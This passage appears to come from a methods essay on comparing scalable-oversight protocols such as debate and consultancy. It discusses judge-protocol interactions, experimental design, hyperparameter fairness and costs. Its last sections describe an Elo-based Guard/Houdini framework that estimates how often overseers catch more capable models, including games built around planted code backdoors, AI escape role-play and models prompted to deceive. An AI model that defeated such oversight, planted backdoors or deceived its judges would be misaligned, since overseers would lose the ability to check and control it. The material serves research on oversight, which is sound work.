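Fine-tuning improved the judge under both protocols, but it added 12 points to consultancy and only 6 to debate, which moved consultancy from behind debate to ahead of it. Two teams that each tested only one version of the judge, one off-the-shelf and the other fine-tuned, would therefore recommend different protocols. If both published, readers might suspect a mistake, although both results would be correct.

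An interaction doesn't have to reverse the ranking. If debate had scored 84% with the fine-tuned judge, it would still have led by 2 points, and the interaction would have been −2. An interaction that leaves the ranking unchanged can appear in percentage points but not in odds, whereas a reversal appears in both. Suppose debate raises one judge's accuracy from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93.1%. The interaction is −6.9 percentage points, but debate has multiplied both judges' odds of being right by 1.5, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as an odds ratio.

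Studies have already found that the effect of a protocol can depend on the models used. On text tasks with no information hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct question answering when GPT-3.5 was the judge and lost to it when Gemma 7B was. Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in three of their five pairings.

The cause of an interaction is harder to identify. Elasky and colleagues first credited the critic's advantage over the judge, not the judge's raw capability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later attributed the benefit to judges above a capability threshold.

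Their own figures partly support each view. On programming problems, the judge that benefited could solve 65.2% by itself, while the two that didn't could solve 59.0% and 52.0%, which is consistent with a threshold. But on the grid puzzles, both judges benefited, although they could solve only 12.5% and 28.8%. A threshold might still exist in some broader measure of capability. Five pairings can't settle this, because the judge and debater changed together, and often the task did too.

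Interactions take more data to detect than simple differences because they combine the error from four scores instead of two. With 400 separate questions behind each score in the invented example, the interaction's standard error would be about 4.2 points, so a measured interaction of −6 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about 1,550 questions per score. They would need fewer if they used the same questions for all four scores, since an unusually hard question would then tend to lower all of them.

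### Reference conditions and crossed designs

Teams could make their results easier to compare by sharing a reference condition, which is one combination of judge, debaters, protocols and questions that every study runs in addition to its own. Suppose one team finds that debate leads consultancy by 4 points with an off-the-shelf judge, and a second team finds that debate trails by 2 with a fine-tuned judge. If the second team also runs the first team's condition and gets a 4-point lead, the 6-point difference must come from something it deliberately changed.

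If the second team instead finds that debate trails by 1 point in the reference condition, then most of the disagreement comes from unintended differences, such as how the software parses verdicts. Fine-tuning the judge would account for only 1 of the 6 points.

The reference models should have open weights. Engels and colleagues had to leave one model out of their debate experiment because its hosting service had dropped it. They also acknowledge that providers may have updated other models during the two months of testing.

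A shared reference shows the combined effect of everything a study changed. If the second team had both fine-tuned its judge and trained its debaters, it still couldn't tell which change mattered. A crossed design can separate the two effects by testing every judge condition with every debater condition under every protocol. Two kinds of judge, two kinds of debater and three protocols make 12 combinations. The researchers can then check whether judge training changes debate's lead, whether debater training does, and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

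A new judge can often give final verdicts on saved transcripts, but changing the judge that supplies the rewards means training new debaters. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge only for final verdicts, so their experiment can't show what debaters would have learned from its rewards.

### Equal settings and equal effort

Even a crossed design can favour one protocol through the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Researchers often give every protocol the same hyperparameters, but a value that suits one protocol can ruin training for another. In debate training, both players change at once, so a large update that helps the proposer against the current critic may not work against the critic it meets next. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues needed a quarter of their baseline's learning rate to keep debate training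 stable.

These invented figures show how much the choice could matter:

| Learning rate | Proposer accuracy without a critic | Proposer accuracy with debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 72% | 60% | −12 |
| Lower | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Best for each protocol | 72% | 74% | +2 |

Each of the first two rows compares the protocols under identical settings, but the results are opposite. The last row is more useful to a developer, who would tune whichever protocol they adopted. Its comparison is fair only if both protocols were tuned with equal effort, which means trying the same number of settings for each, using a similar amount of compute on the search and choosing the best settings by the same rule.

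Trying more prompts for one protocol than for another can give it a false lead. Suppose a team tries ten debate prompts and two consultancy prompts, all equally good, and chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring debate prompt will appear about 3.1 points better than it is and the highest-scoring consultancy prompt about 1.1 points better, giving debate a false lead of about 2 points. Testing the chosen prompts on new questions removes this error, but if some prompts really are better, the team is still more likely to have found one for the protocol with more attempts.

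The 2026 comparison by Kenton and colleagues shows how hard it is to treat protocols alike. They pooled three baseline runs that used different random seeds (the numbers that control chance events in training) and four debate runs that used different word limits or prompts. Pooling the debate runs was fairer than reporting only the best one, which would have given debate extra chances to win. But the spread among those runs reflects both chance and the differences in settings.

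They also located each run's peak using the true answers, so the peaks show what each protocol can reach, not what a developer without those answers would get. The stopping rule should therefore be chosen as carefully as the learning rate. Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps may understate debate, which learned more slowly in their experiment, while comparing peaks hides the risk of training for too long.

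### The cost of a full comparison

A team comparing three protocols under three reward-giving judges, with five seeds for each combination, needs 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 training runs. At roughly $250 a run, the estimate for one small 2026 setup, the total is about $11,250. That price was for a long debate format, so runs without a critic would cost less.

Trying two learning rates for each of the nine combinations beforehand would add 18 runs, or $4,500. Repeating the 45 runs on three tasks would take 135 runs and cost $33,750. A larger model could easily cost ten times as much per run, so the original 45 runs alone would cost more than $100,000.

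A team could save money by running all three protocols with one judge and only one of the protocols with the other two judges. That would require 25 runs across five combinations and cost about $6,250. To estimate the other four combinations, the team has to assume that the effects of judge and protocol simply add up. In the invented example, it would have both consultancy scores and debate's score with the off-the-shelf judge. It would add fine-tuning's 12-point gain under consultancy to debate's 74% and predict 86%. The true score is 80%, and the 6-point error is the interaction between judge and protocol, which the team can't measure with the cheaper design.

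With three tasks, another option is a Latin square, which uses nine of the 27 combinations of protocol, judge and task. Each protocol is paired once with each judge and once with each task, so the experiment needs 45 runs instead of 135. But if one judge is unusually bad at one task, the only protocol tested with that combination will look worse than it is.

Cutting the number of seeds from five to two reduces the original plan to 18 runs, or $4,500. Suppose a protocol's final accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. With five seeds per combination, the 95% confidence interval for an interaction would extend about 3.8 points either way. With two, it would extend about 7.9 points, partly because two runs give a poor estimate of the variation. An interaction of −6 points would therefore be distinguishable from zero with five seeds but not with two.

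If the main question is whether judge training changes the ranking of two protocols, I think the best value is to test only those two, with two judges and all five seeds. This takes 20 runs and costs about $5,000. It drops the third protocol and the third judge but keeps the comparison that the other ways of saving money would weaken or lose.

### Comparing at a fixed capability gap

All these designs compare protocols using particular models, and the results may not carry over to the next generation of models. Engels and colleagues instead ask how well oversight works when the overseen system is more capable than its overseer by a given amount. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.

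The other games are Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer, Backdoor Code, in which a reviewer looks for a fault planted in a program, and Wargames, in which an AI system role-plays an escape. For each game, the method works like this:

1. Each model plays as Guard against each model as Houdini, and the researchers record how often the Guard wins.
2. They fit two Elo ratings to every model, one for each role, so that the predicted win rates come as close as possible to the recorded ones.
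3. They plot these ratings against the models' general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better.
4. They fit a line for each role and use the two lines to predict how a Guard would do against a Houdini that is more capable by any chosen amount.

The predicted win rates come from the Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used, so a judge rated 200 points above the debaters should reach the right verdict about 76% of the time.

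The fitted line can have a flat section at either end, for models too weak to play and for models that already play as well as possible. Between them, it rises steadily:

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here g is general capability, g₁ is the level at which improvement begins, and E₁ is the rating at that level. If the slope α is 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general capability is 50 points better at the game. The researchers include the flat sections only when doing so improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. They checked the shape on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the ratings showed all three sections.

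In debates on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were better judges, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat as capability increased. Flat ratings are plausible because the honest and dishonest debaters improve together. But Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, in which case the debaters' ratings should fall. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each dataset and no best-of-N, so this disagreement also has several possible causes.

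"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed when the system under oversight is 400 Elo points more capable than its overseer. The estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's lead is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The games also involve different tasks, so the figures don't rank protocols for the same job.

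The estimates for a 400-point gap also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair in the experiment was more than 274 points apart.

The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a model is 500 points more capable than its overseer, its Houdini rating is 300 points above the overseer's Guard rating, and both lines have a slope of 1. A single step succeeds about 15% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds about 43% of the time, and both succeed about 18% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to about 16%. These figures assume that failures at different steps are independent, which may be wrong if related models share weaknesses.

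Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like, and that they prompted models to deceive because they couldn't fine-tune many of the commercial ones. The Elo formula also makes the strong assumption that a model has the same rating as a judge whichever debaters it hears. The ratings therefore can't show that a judge favours debaters from its own developer, or checks one critic's claims but merely repeats another's. The method lets the effect of capability differ between games, but it assumes no interaction between particular judges and debaters within a game.

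Judges can also differ in training when the capability gap is held constant. Fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on debates could make it a much better judge without changing its general capability much. Researchers could account for this by fitting separate lines for off-the-shelf and fine-tuned judges in debate, then doing the same for consultancy on the same questions. If the line for fine-tuned judges were higher but less steep, training would help the less capable judges most.
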